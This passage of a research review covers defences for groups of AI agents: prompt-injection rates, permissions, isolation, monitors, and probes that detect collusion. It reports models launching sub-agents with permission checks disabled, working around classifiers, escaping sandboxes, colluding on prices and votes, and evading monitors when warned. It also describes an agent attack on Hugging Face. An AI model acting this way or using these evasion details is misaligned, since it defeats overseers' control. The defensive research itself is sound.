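On average, five of the exposures succeed. To reduce the chance of any success to 1%, a developer would have to cut the success rate per exposure to about one in 100,000.

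Even a test in which every attack fails can't establish a rate that low. With all safeguards on, Fable 5.1 withstood all 1,100 attempts in the browsing test. If those attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.27%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would have a 93% chance of at least one success in 1,000 exposures. The testers had also developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and an attacker who adapted the attacks to the new safeguards might do better.

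However, the simple formula can exaggerate the danger because real exposures are not independent. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 was operating a screen without safeguards, injections succeeded 17.8% of the time in one attempt and 78.6% within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% by the 24th. The actual rate was probably lower because some scenarios are easy to attack and others withstand any number of attempts.

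Dependence is less reassuring when many copies of a model read the same text. Anthropic warns that if an attack works, one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. If every copy reacts in the same way, a given email has only a 0.5% chance of succeeding, but one that succeeds compromises all thousand agents at once.

These calculations cover only entry, so they would give the same answer for a thousand agents that never communicate. Spread depends on contacts and the chance of adoption, and the direct harm a compromised agent can do depends on its permissions. So a company could face frequent entries that never spread, or a single entry that reaches every agent it runs.

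### When the injected text comes from a peer

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) compared injections from different sources in a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator assigned work to agents that retrieved documents, ran code, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. The researchers tried 50 texts for each of 14 types of attack. Injections succeeded 43% of the time in the output of outside tools, 31% in messages from other agents, and 19% in the user's input.

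Attacks sent through peer messages thus succeeded less often than those in documents and other outside data, but still often enough to matter. Both rates probably overstate the risk for current models, because the agents ran on three models from 2024 and Paul and Nandy reported the worst model's result for each type of attack. It is also unclear whether the 31% rate for peer messages assumes that an attacker has already compromised the sending agent. If it does, and the two steps are independent, an injection in a document would compromise a second agent through the first in about 0.43 × 0.31, or 13%, of cases.

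Paul and Nandy then added a filter at the boundary of every agent. It cut the success rate of injections through tool output from 43% to 9.5%, but the rate for injections through peer messages stayed at 31%. If other researchers confirm this, it would be strong evidence that a filter tested on web pages may fail on messages between agents. It is odd, though, that the peer-message rate didn't fall at least slightly, because the filter limited message length and one of the four kinds of peer attack relied on very long messages.

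Other evidence suggests that rates for web pages may not carry over. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that agents are more likely to follow instructions in some places than in others. An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times more often when the instruction was in a code project's documentation than when it was elsewhere. Across workplace tools, injections generally worked better in the chat service Slack and the code-sharing site GitHub than in Confluence or Jira, which teams use for documents and task tracking.

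The way the injections failed may matter even more for groups. Of the failed injections, the agent using GPT-4o ignored 81.3% and explicitly refused only 0.7%. GPT-5.4 also ignored them more often than it refused. An agent can ignore a stray instruction on a web page and still do its job, but a sub-agent that ignored its orchestrator would be useless. An agent that resists injections mainly by ignoring them could therefore be much less resistant to a message it is supposed to act on, though nobody has yet tested this directly.

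Telling agents to ignore all outside instructions would not work either. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents against injection, gives the example of a website that asks for a code from the user's inbox to confirm an action. An agent has to follow that instruction to finish its task. Agents that hand each other work normally have to follow outside instructions in the same way.

### Limits that hold whatever other agents say

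Ordinary software outside the model enforces permissions. It decides whether to allow an action based on which agent is asking and for what, not on the conversation that led to the request. If an agent that sorts invoices has no access to the payment system, it can't pay an invoice, even if 500 other agents insist. Because majority pressure and clever wording don't affect permissions, they are more dependable in a group than any defence that relies on the model to refuse.

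In Paul and Nandy's tests, restricting each agent to the tools for its role stopped every observed attempt to use tools outside that role. But injection through peer messages stayed at 31%, and injection through tool output fell only from 43% to 34%. Attackers could still mislead agents into doing harm with their permitted tools. For example, a compliance agent can wrongly approve a document using only the tools for its role.

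Permissions also fail if an agent can get another to act for it. Suppose the invoice agent asks a payment agent to pay a bill, and the payment agent does so because the request came from another agent in the group. The payment agent has stayed within its permissions, but the limit on the invoice agent hasn't prevented the payment. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. One remedy is to have the payment software check each request against a record that no other agent can edit, such as a list of suppliers that a person has approved.

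The agents must also be unable to change or bypass the limits. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model launched sub-agents with permission checks disabled, and others in which it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own. However, a rate just under 0.01% would still mean nearly 100 cases in a million completions, and a large team of agents can produce a great many completions. Software that sets every new agent's permissions, without letting the parent agent change them, would remove the opportunity to launch sub-agents with checks disabled.

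### Keeping instructions apart from data

An operator can also restrict which texts may influence an agent's actions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions a Microsoft system, FIDES, that does this through information-flow control. This older security technique tracks where data came from and applies fixed rules about where it may go.

In outline, software labels text from the user or operator as trusted and text from web pages, emails and other outside sources as untrusted. Anything the agent derives from untrusted text is also labelled untrusted. Before the agent takes a risky action, the software checks the labels on the information the action relies on. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a colleague a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to send it to a stranger instead. However persuasive the page is, the software blocks an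 email to the stranger because that address came from the page. It allows the email to the colleague because the user supplied that address.

If an agent reads untrusted text before planning its next steps, all its plans soon become untrusted too. To avoid this, a separate model without tools can read the text and return only data in a fixed format, such as a date or a price.

In a group, trust labels must stay attached to text as it passes between agents. If a research agent summarises a malicious page for a booking agent, and the software trusts every message from another agent, the attacker's instruction becomes trusted after one step. The same can happen through shared files and memory. If the labels persist, the booking agent is protected even when the attacker has fully compromised the research agent.

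This should be feasible where one company runs the software around every agent. It is harder across companies, because the recipient can't check another firm's labels. Treating all outside messages as untrusted is safer, but the agents would lose much of their usefulness because they could do little at another agent's request. Labels also don't ensure that information is true, so a false price in the right format would pass, as the lying scout's reports did in Anthropic's experiment.

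### How shared infrastructure undoes isolation

Two agents are isolated from each other only if neither can read anything the other has written, directly or through a third agent. Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 pairs that could communicate, and a single service that all of them can read from and write to connects every pair. The software repository connected agents this way in the Hugging Face incident, as GitHub did on a smaller scale in AISI's test.

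Inspecting one sandbox at a time can miss connections between agents that use a shared service. Developers can prevent these connections by giving each agent its own copy of the service, or by letting agents read from it but not write to it. Unrestricted internet access makes isolation nearly impossible because so many public sites accept text from anyone.

A sandbox can also have an ordinary security flaw. An outside tester found that Mythos 5.1 had exploited one to read files beyond its environment, an incident Anthropic rated low severity. Sandboxes around different agents don't fail independently, because developers usually create them from a common template. A flaw in one is therefore likely to be in all of them, and copies of one model are likely to find it in the same way.

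### Monitors that read one agent at a time

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 trajectories. They scored each one partly by the probability that it rates a harmful trajectory as more suspicious than a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99 for prompt injections and 0.95 for harmful tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking requests to a single agent. Monitors that judged the content of the text scored only 0.52 for injections. An operator who wants to catch an injected agent should therefore monitor its actions.

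These scores are probably optimistic, because a language model wrote much of each trajectory, including the results of the simulated tools. Even so, on split tasks the monitors were poor at raising the alarm at the right time, meaning after the agent's first harmful step but no later than its last. With injections, the agent typically went from its first harmful step to its last within two messages. Delay matters more in a group, because stopping an agent doesn't take back what it has already sent to others.

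False alarms also increase with the size of the group. Pramod and colleagues measured how much harm the monitors caught when they could flag up to 10% of harmless trajectories. In a team of a thousand well-behaved agents, that would allow 100 false alarms, and a real alarm could easily be missed among them.

A per-agent monitor is less likely to recognise work spread over several agents than the same work done by one. This is the main reason to test monitors that combine records across agents. Newer models may be even harder to monitor. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing hidden side tasks undetected and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which it considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

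### Four defences against four threats

None of the four defences fully covers any of the threats in the table below. The failures in the last column are the hardest for them to cover, because the agents may do nothing that a safeguard would normally look for. Reid and colleagues list several such failures within a single organisation. For example, information can get lost between agents, and agents can reinforce each other's errors or make wrong assumptions about what the others know.

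| Defence | An injected agent | Spread between agents | Collusion | Failure with no bad agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety training | Partly covered: Anthropic measured 86–90% refusals, but for harmful requests from users | Partly covered: several newer models resisted harmful ideas from peers in experiments | Partly covered: Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels, but Fable 5 proposed them again | Partly covered: newer models narrowed the ethics gap, but only in some tasks |
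| Injection resistance | Partly covered: 0–13% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded despite safeguards | Partly covered: warnings stopped most self-copying messages, but Paul and Nandy's filter didn't reduce peer injection | Not covered: in theory and experiments, sellers collude without any injection | Not covered: by definition, there is no injected text to resist |
| Permissions and isolation | Partly covered: in tests, role limits stopped the use of other tools, but not misuse of an agent's own | Partly covered: isolation blocks contact in principle, but a shared repository undid it at OpenAI | Partly covered: operators can block messages, but in theory sellers can collude without them | Partly covered: limits could have prevented most of the server sabotage, but not neglected duties |
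| Per-agent monitors | Partly covered: Pramod and colleagues found high detection scores in simulated trajectories | Untested: OpenAI's claim that its monitor would have caught the Hugging Face attack is retrospective | Partly covered: language models caught some price-fixing emails, but the emails don't reveal silent price matching | Untested: the experiments on teams that neglected ethics didn't include such monitors |

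## Tests of defences that watch or restrict the whole group

So far, researchers testing group-level defences have mostly studied monitors that combine information from several agents. They have tested few of the possible changes to how agents interact, even though some would be easier to implement than monitors.

### Linking conversations from different accounts

A developer that hosts agents for many customers can look for split-up attacks by comparing conversations across accounts. Comparing each new request with every earlier conversation would be too slow for live use, so the monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* compares it with clusters of similar conversations instead. It works in four steps:

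1. A standard monitor reads the current conversation and scores how suspicious it is, from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The software compares the embedding with the average of each existing cluster. The conversation joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps a store of its suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from.
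4. If the current request is fairly suspicious, or the cluster has collected enough suspicious conversations, a language model reads the request alongside the related ones and decides whether to refuse it.

Few requests reach the fourth step, so the extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

The test hid 50 hacking campaigns, each split between agents in different accounts, among harmless coding and web conversations. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81–87% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations (the false-alarm rate). The standard monitor caught 75% with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, both with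 a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%.

The improvement is modest. It looks larger at a looser setting, where the new monitor caught 85% of campaigns while disrupting 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.0% for the standard monitor at the same catch rate. The new monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would disrupt about 15,000 of every million harmless conversations. Refusing one request doesn't necessarily end a campaign either, since the attacker can try again. The standard monitor caught more than half of the campaigns, so many of the fragments must have looked suspicious on their own. The test therefore provides little evidence about the hardest case in theory, where each fragment is identical to ordinary work and the clusters would have hardly any suspicion to add up.

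Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked spent two months attacking successive versions of it. They found that related requests could end up in separate clusters, which delayed the review, so the final version checks several nearby clusters. In 644 sessions, some of the attackers planted false approvals to mislead the language model in the fourth step, and the monitor caught 82% of these sessions. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of refusing, because the attackers reused variants of the same text in different accounts.

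This kind of monitoring reduces customers' privacy, because the developer has to store their conversations and compare them with one another. It also covers only the conversations that one developer hosts.

### Finding the messages behind a decision

When one company runs all the agents in a team, it already knows which records belong together, but it may not know which messages led an agent to break a rule. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) introduced Collective Dependence Analysis to find those messages. The method deletes messages from what the agent has read, measures how its decision changes, and looks for the smallest deletion that would have prevented the violation.

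Take an agent that could switch off an audit log, which its rules forbid. The software shows the agent a set of messages S and reads the model's probabilities for "off" and "on". The support for switching the log off, h(S), is the base-2 logarithm of the odds of "off" against "on", with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 4 as 4. A support of 3, for example, means odds of 8 to 1. Let M be all the messages and ∅ none of them. The necessity δ and sufficiency s of message i are then

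δᵢ = h(M) − h(M without i)

sᵢ = h(i alone) − h(∅).

Suppose two agents report that the security team has approved switching off the log. Either report is enough to convince the agent that receives them, so support is 3 with both reports, 3 with either one and 0 with neither. Each report has a necessity of 3 − 3 = 0 and a sufficiency of 3 − 0 = 3. Deleting one message at a time would wrongly suggest that neither report mattered, because support stays at 3 as long as the other remains.

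Other messages work only in combination. An agent might learn from one message that the logs go to a server called Kestrel, and from another that Kestrel has to go offline for maintenance. If the agent needs both facts before it will act, each message has a necessity of 3 and a sufficiency of 0, and deleting either one stops the agent from acting.

A conversation of 50 messages has about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, far too many to test, so the method starts with two quick searches. The first deletes every message, then restores them one at a time, leaving out any that would bring back too much support. In the example with two reports, restoring either one brings support back to 3, so both stay out. The second search adds messages until support returns, then drops any that aren't needed to keep it, which in the example leaves a single report. The software then tests every combination of at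 most eight shortlisted messages and picks the smallest set whose deletion removes at least 70% of the support that the messages had added. For 50 messages, this takes at most 558 evaluations of the model.

Chidichimo first tested the method on 2,520 artificial conversations with planted messages that supported breaking a rule. The main results cover the 1,670 in which the model favoured the forbidden action and the messages had made it more likely. Deleting the messages the method selected and running the agent again reduced violations from 93% to 6%. Deleting only the message with the highest necessity left 45%, and deleting the same number of messages at random left 88%. When three messages were interchangeable, deleting the strongest one left violations unchanged at 99%, while deleting the method's selection left 10%.

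The method was better at preventing violations than at explaining them. On two kinds of task that Chidichimo had not used to tune it, the violation rate was only 8%, but the method identified exactly the right pair of interchangeable messages in 65% of cases. There is also little evidence about groups of three messages that work only together, because 83% of the conversations involving them did not qualify for the analysis.

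In a less artificial test, agents running on Llama 3.3 wrote their own messages while preparing to deploy software. They broke a rule against disabling the audit log in 503 of 2,400 decisions, and 485 of these violations qualified for analysis. The method's deletions reduced violations from 98% to 9% and raised correct decisions about whether to deploy from 20% to 79%. In 61% of these cases the messages were interchangeable, and in 5% they worked only in combination. If this pattern is common, a defence that removes the single worst message will often fail. However, all 485 violations came from one task, and the agents never broke the rule in 1,800 decisions on a second task.

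Deleting messages also corrected false beliefs. In Terrarium, a simulation in which agents coordinate through shared message boards, some agents lied that a participant would be travelling all week and couldn't attend a meeting. In 220 cases where other agents had believed the lie, they were asked again. They repeated the false answer 58% of the time with the full conversation and 2% of the time after the deletions. Correct answers rose from 18% to 80%. The method deleted about half of each conversation on average, but deleting the same number of messages at random still left 41% of answers false. Llama 3.3 chose which messages to delete, although the agents ran on other companies' models, so an operator may not need access to the agents' own probabilities.

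### Deleting messages also disrupts good decisions

The method finds what supports a decision, whether the decision is right or wrong. Chidichimo applied it to recorded games of Among Us, in which players try to identify and vote out hidden impostors. In 130 cases where an agent had voted against an innocent player, the deletions reduced votes against that player from 89% to 39%. But 63% of the new votes still went to innocent players, often different ones. In 266 cases where the agent had correctly voted against an impostor, the deletions reduced those votes from 92% to 54%.

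The damage was worse in a Terrarium task in which some agents tried to steer others towards poor assignments. The deletions reduced repetition of the original choice from 82% to 60% when a better assignment was available, and from 97% to 55% when the original choice was already as good as any other. Running the method on every decision would therefore undo many good ones, so someone has to establish first that a decision is wrong.

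Asking a strong language model to read the whole conversation worked about as well. GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the planted messages in 2,516 of the 2,520 artificial conversations. In the deployment task, deleting the messages it flagged left 9% violations, the same as Chidichimo's method. Astra deleted twice as many messages (an average of 5.4 versus 2.7), but the agents then made correct deployment decisions more often (89% versus 79%). Claude Fable 5.1 refused 85% of these requests, which limits its use for investigating misconduct.

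The two approaches have different strengths. Chidichimo built an alarm that uses the agent's own model to estimate what the agent will do and warns just before it acts. When each monitor could issue as many warnings as there were violations, 98% of this alarm's warnings were correct, compared with 72% of Astra's. But Astra was much better at distinguishing messages that together made a case for the forbidden action from similar ones that didn't, such as messages saying that logs were going to Kestrel but the maintenance concerned another server. An operator would probably want a strong reader to judge whether an action is harmful, and the agent's own model to predict whether the agent will take it.

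### Looking for collusion inside the models

Reading messages doesn't help if agents hide their agreement in ordinary-looking text. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, looked for collusion in the agents' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on activations from four-agent committees in which two agents had instructions to secretly steer the vote towards a worse option. The probe learned to tell the colluders from the honest agents.

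The probe scores each agent, and the monitor then has to combine the scores. If four agents score 3.0, 2.4, 0.2 and 0.0, one method takes the highest score, 3.0. Another subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, which gives 2.7 − 0.1 = 2.6. A third ignores the scores and measures how similarly the agents represent their shared conversation, since hidden signals might disturb that similarity. Rose and colleagues tested five methods and argue that none is likely to be best in every case, because the right choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows.

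Their hardest test for a monitor that reads messages was a game of blackjack. One agent counted cards and told a partner when to raise its bets, using a code they had invented beforehand and hidden in table talk. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game as collusion, including the honest ones, when asked to look for suspicious behaviour. The probes had not been trained on blackjack. The other new settings include sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. The table uses the same measure as the tests of per-agent monitors, in which guessing scores 0.5.

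| Agents' model | Blackjack, best method | Blackjack, worst method | Other new settings, best method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The best methods did very well at blackjack, but an operator has to choose a method before seeing the results. With GPT-OSS, a bad choice would have done worse than guessing. A method with a high score can also miss most collusion when false alarms are kept rare. For Llama in the other new settings, the best method caught only 38% of colluding runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight Qwen agents, the best score in those settings was 0.64, although detection in blackjack remained easy.

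Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on agents that had no instructions to collude. Two agents had to review each other's work, but a software bug cut their messages too short for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the other's work anyway. Three of the five methods did no better than chance at detecting these cases, and the best scored 0.73. The agents' explanations mentioned coordination in only two of the 229 cases, so reading them wouldn't have helped much either. It is unclear how many of the cases were collusion rather than careless reviewing.

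The probes take little compute, but they need access to every agent's activations. Developers have this access for their own models, as does anyone running open-weight models. A company that rents a closed model does not, although the provider could run the probes for it. In an open market, probably nobody would have access to all the agents' activations.

### Whether the probes detect a decision or an instruction

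All the colluders in the training data had instructions to collude, and none of the honest agents did. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the instructions, whether or not the agent followed them. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this by adding agents that received the same instructions and refused. The original probe could not distinguish these agents from the colluders (it scored 0.46). A second published detector, which they rebuilt because its code was unavailable, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

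They then trained a better probe, using refusers among the honest examples. It caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But the refusers' instructions included a sentence saying that they had declined, which the probe could have picked up. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and kept only what the agents had written, the probe's score at separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

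Measuring detection after the vote can also inflate the results. At that point, a rule that flags any group with a vote for the colluders' option scores 0.99 without looking inside a model, but the same rule detects nothing before the vote. The comparison with monitors that read the public discussion also needs care, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote, which left those monitors very little to find.

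The decision itself does seem to leave some trace. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions that let them choose whether to join, then trained a probe to distinguish those that joined from those that refused. This probe scored 0.73 on the earlier test with the instructions removed. Its best version caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and training on more examples didn't help.

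A probe that detects instructions is still useful when the operator can't see those instructions, for instance after a prompt injection. It may also detect goals that come from training. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a colluding goal into some agents and gave them no instructions to collude, the probe separated them from honest agents almost perfectly. But at the threshold set in the earlier tests, it also flagged 21–28% of honest groups, so an operator would have to reset the threshold for each new setting.

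Agents that know about the monitor are harder to catch. The share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71% when the researchers warned the agents that a monitor was reading their internal state, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the detection threshold recovered much of the loss. The researchers did not test agents trained to beat the monitor, which would be a more serious challenge.

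### Monitoring on a limited budget

A strong model that reads every message in a large group may cost nearly as much to run as the agents themselves. A monitor can instead inspect only some of the conversations. Chidichimo mentions earlier work on monitors that actively inspect ongoing conversations, often under a limited budget, and the Arbiter Agent takes this approach.

Which messages a monitor reads matters a great deal for catching group failures. Suppose a monitor reads a random 10% of messages. If any one of five messages would reveal the problem, the monitor has a 41% chance of reading at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵). If the problem shows only when two particular messages are read together, the chance is about 1%. A monitor that can read only a small share of messages therefore has to choose them based on signs of trouble, for example by reading the messages that a suspicious agent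 received.

Checking repeatedly causes a different problem. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a hundred checks of an honest group produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. Rose and colleagues propose a solution from statistics. The monitor turns each round's evidence into a factor E that averages at most 1 when nobody is colluding, and multiplies the factors together:

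W = E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₜ.

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. For α = 1%, the threshold is 100. If each round multiplies W by 3, W is 81 after four rounds and 243 after five, so the alarm goes off in the fifth round. The chance of a false alarm stays at or below 1% however long the monitor watches an honest group.

The guarantee holds only if E averages at most 1 for honest groups in the setting where the monitor runs. Mohsin and Rahman found that a threshold they had set in the usual way produced too many false alarms on instructions with unfamiliar wording, which suggests that this condition may be hard to meet. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested the procedure at scale.

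### Restricting and rewriting messages

Limiting who can message whom is one of the better-tested ways to change a group. It reduced the spread of injections and ideas in the experiments on compromised agents, but it may also keep agents from getting information they need. Teams already lose ethical constraints when a manager divides up the work, and tighter limits could make this worse.

Limits on messages do less against agents that already share a bad goal. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, some agents were instructed to collude. In episodes where groups of two or more could talk privately, all the agents with these instructions voted for the worse option 41% of the time. In episodes where agents had similar instructions but no private channel, and each believed it was acting alone, they all did so 43% of the time. The study wasn't designed to test communication limits, and the instructions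 already gave the agents a goal, so they had little left to negotiate. Agents that had to work out a plan together would probably depend more on the channel.

Software can also paraphrase every message before delivery to remove any code hidden in the choice of words. Rose and colleagues report that earlier researchers tested this and found it can fail. A code can survive if it depends on meaning instead of wording, and paraphrasing may also remove details that honest agents need, such as an exact file name.

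### Checkers from another model family

Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so a checker from another family might catch more, but the evidence for this is thin. Mohsin and Rahman asked two models to read the public discussions of agents running on Qwen3 14B. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same Qwen model caught 10% of collusion attempts and Mistral Small, from another family, caught 25%. But Mistral Small is also larger, with 24 billion parameters, and the two models were equally good at ranking groups by suspicion overall. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's success with Llama agents could be due to its much greater capability rather than its different family.

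A fair test would compare equally capable checkers from the agents' own model family and from a different one, and count how often each misses what the agents missed. Until someone runs that test, using a checker from a different family is a sensible precaution with an unknown benefit. It also adds problems, such as Fable 5.1's refusals, and means showing the agents' conversations to a second company.

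### Identities, reputation and rules for acting

Reliable identities would help monitors as well as agents. Makins and colleagues (2026), cited by Mohsin and Rahman, found that an attack split between copies of a model gets past monitors that check one copy at a time, unless the defender knows which copies belong together. Cryptographic signatures can establish who wrote a message, and agents in the Hugging Face incident adopted them without being told to. But a signature doesn't show whether the message is true or whether an attacker controls the sender.

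Reputation systems for agents are still mostly proposals. An old problem is that a cheat can escape a bad reputation by opening a new account. The six people who attacked the stateful monitor used 1,159 accounts between them. Suppose cheating once earns $300 and a new account costs $10. If newcomers get full trust at once, cheating is always profitable. If newcomers must first work 50 rounds for $10 less per round than established agents, starting again costs $510 and cheating loses money. Honest newcomers bear the same cost, so a system strict enough to deter cheats also makes it harder for new agents to compete.

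Rose and colleagues cite a finding by Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) that prohibition alone doesn't prevent collusion when agents are under pressure to optimise. Economic theory suggests other measures, such as hiding rivals' prices or making it easier for new sellers to enter the market, but these tests did not try them on language-model agents.

Voting rules involve a similar trade-off. In a committee of four with two colluders, a majority rule lets the colluders win by persuading one honest member. A unanimity rule would let either honest member stop them, but it would also let a single colluder block any good decision.

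A group can also fail because one member acts too soon. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva studied a game in which each agent knows part of the answer and any of them can end the game with a final guess, even an uncertain one. They propose monitoring each agent to detect such a failure before the agent acts. Because every check adds delay, monitoring is easiest to justify for irreversible actions.

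In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues propose a rule for when a group may act on its conclusion and when a person must review it. After each round of debate, the software finds similar past debates with known answers and uses them to estimate cautiously how likely the current answer is to be right. The group acts only if this estimate exceeds the user's threshold. For example, if the group was right in 47 of 50 similar debates, its success rate was 94%, but the lower limit at 95% confidence is about 85%. With a threshold of 90%, the decision would go to a person.

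This avoids treating agreement among agents as proof that they are right, which matters when they are copies of one model. But the estimate depends on past debates, so if an attacker introduces a false claim unlike anything in them, the software may compare the debate with the wrong cases and let the group act.

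## What developers and governments test and require

Researchers have tried most group-level defences only in experiments. Developers decide which safeguards to use and which tests to run before releasing a model, and they describe some of these decisions in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. A card is good evidence that a developer ran the tests it describes. Companies don't publish everything, though, so a test's absence from the card is weaker evidence that the developer didn't run it.

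### What the system cards test

In August 2026, Anderson found that system cards generally don't include tests of groups of agents. The only two exceptions were a set of basic capability tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 and Vending-Bench Arena, the simulation of competing vending businesses. Anderson was describing system cards in general, so the finding should apply to those from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Only the Arena shows how agents treat each other when their interests conflict, and it covers a single line of business.

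In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic listed its multi-agent tests under capabilities, alongside tests of office work and medical knowledge. None of the headings in the chapters on misuse and alignment mentions groups of agents. This matters because the same behaviour can raise a capability score and be a safety problem. If agents seek each other out and pool what they find, their team's score goes up, but only someone testing for safety would check whether they had permission.

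Anthropic may have begun to fill this gap in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for Anthropic's newest models, and its alignment chapter has a section titled "The Anti-Swarm", so Anderson's count is probably out of date. Other sections cover impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and publishing harmful content to public software registries, which match the conditions in which the July groups formed. Tests on these topics could show how likely one agent is to start such a group, but not what the group would do next.

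Outside testers don't necessarily look at groups of agents either. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release, but under an agreement that covered the model's ability to do AI research.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond it in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Sol's result suggests that much of the July misconduct didn't need a group to start it, assuming the agents in the test had no peers. Astra's result is encouraging, but a test of one agent at a time doesn't show what Astra would do if hundreds of its peers were already cheating. As with prompt injection, a test without failures also can't rule out a failure rate that is too low for the test to detect but still matters among thousands of agents.

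Results also depend on whether the model suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined the model's internal state. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. It may not always make models behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and attacked largely because of what they believed about its scoring.

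### What changed after July 2026

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever" against misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. It now monitors all external use in which Astra calls tools, which takes significant computing power, and has a similar system for internal use. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability Critical under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Because of that rating, OpenAI had to apply safeguards even inside the company, including stricter isolation, monitoring of full trajectories and an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

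Anthropic made similar changes after its own incidents. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Anthropic paused high-risk evaluations and some training, hardened its sandboxes, tightened its requirements for outside evaluators and introduced classifiers that stop models from trying to escape a test. AISI used to give agents internet access by default in its hacking tests, but Anthropic says AISI no longer does.

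The table sorts the main measures by whether they act on one agent or change how agents can interact.

| Measure | Level | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI trains Astra to stay within its task | Single-agent | It changes how each copy behaves |
| OpenAI evaluates alignment before internal use | Single-agent | It tests a model before its copies meet |
| OpenAI monitors full trajectories | Single-agent | Each trajectory belongs to one agent |
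| OpenAI isolates test runs more strictly | Group-level if it removes shared services | Agents lose places to leave messages |
| Anthropic blocks attempts to escape a test | Single-agent | A classifier judges one agent's actions |
| AISI no longer gives internet access as standard | Group-level | Agents can't meet on public websites |

The two group-level measures would probably have done the most to prevent the July groups from forming, although both are ordinary security precautions. The tests of split-up attacks suggest that developers need to compare the records of different agents, but none of the monitoring in the table does this. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so monitoring single agents may also be getting harder.

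Agents on a team have to communicate, so the developer can't isolate them and has to control their channels instead. Anthropic did this in its Fermat run by routing all shared work through one gateway, and Martin adds that an offline monitor reviewed each of the team's actions. Any company that runs all the agents itself can do the same.

### How Anthropic rates the risk of many agents failing together

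In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic cited its earlier assessment that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. By September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, a change it had discussed in its August risk report. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating was still low in November, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with it.

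According to Anderson, Anthropic acknowledges in the August report that a model can be misaligned in some contexts and not in others. Anderson considers Anthropic's view of present risk broadly reasonable, but thinks the company underestimates how widely such failures could be correlated where they would do the most damage. For example, all the agents working in a developer's central code repository could suddenly attempt a takeover. Anderson also expects many of Anthropic's arguments to fail as models become more capable, especially if developers train more agents in groups.

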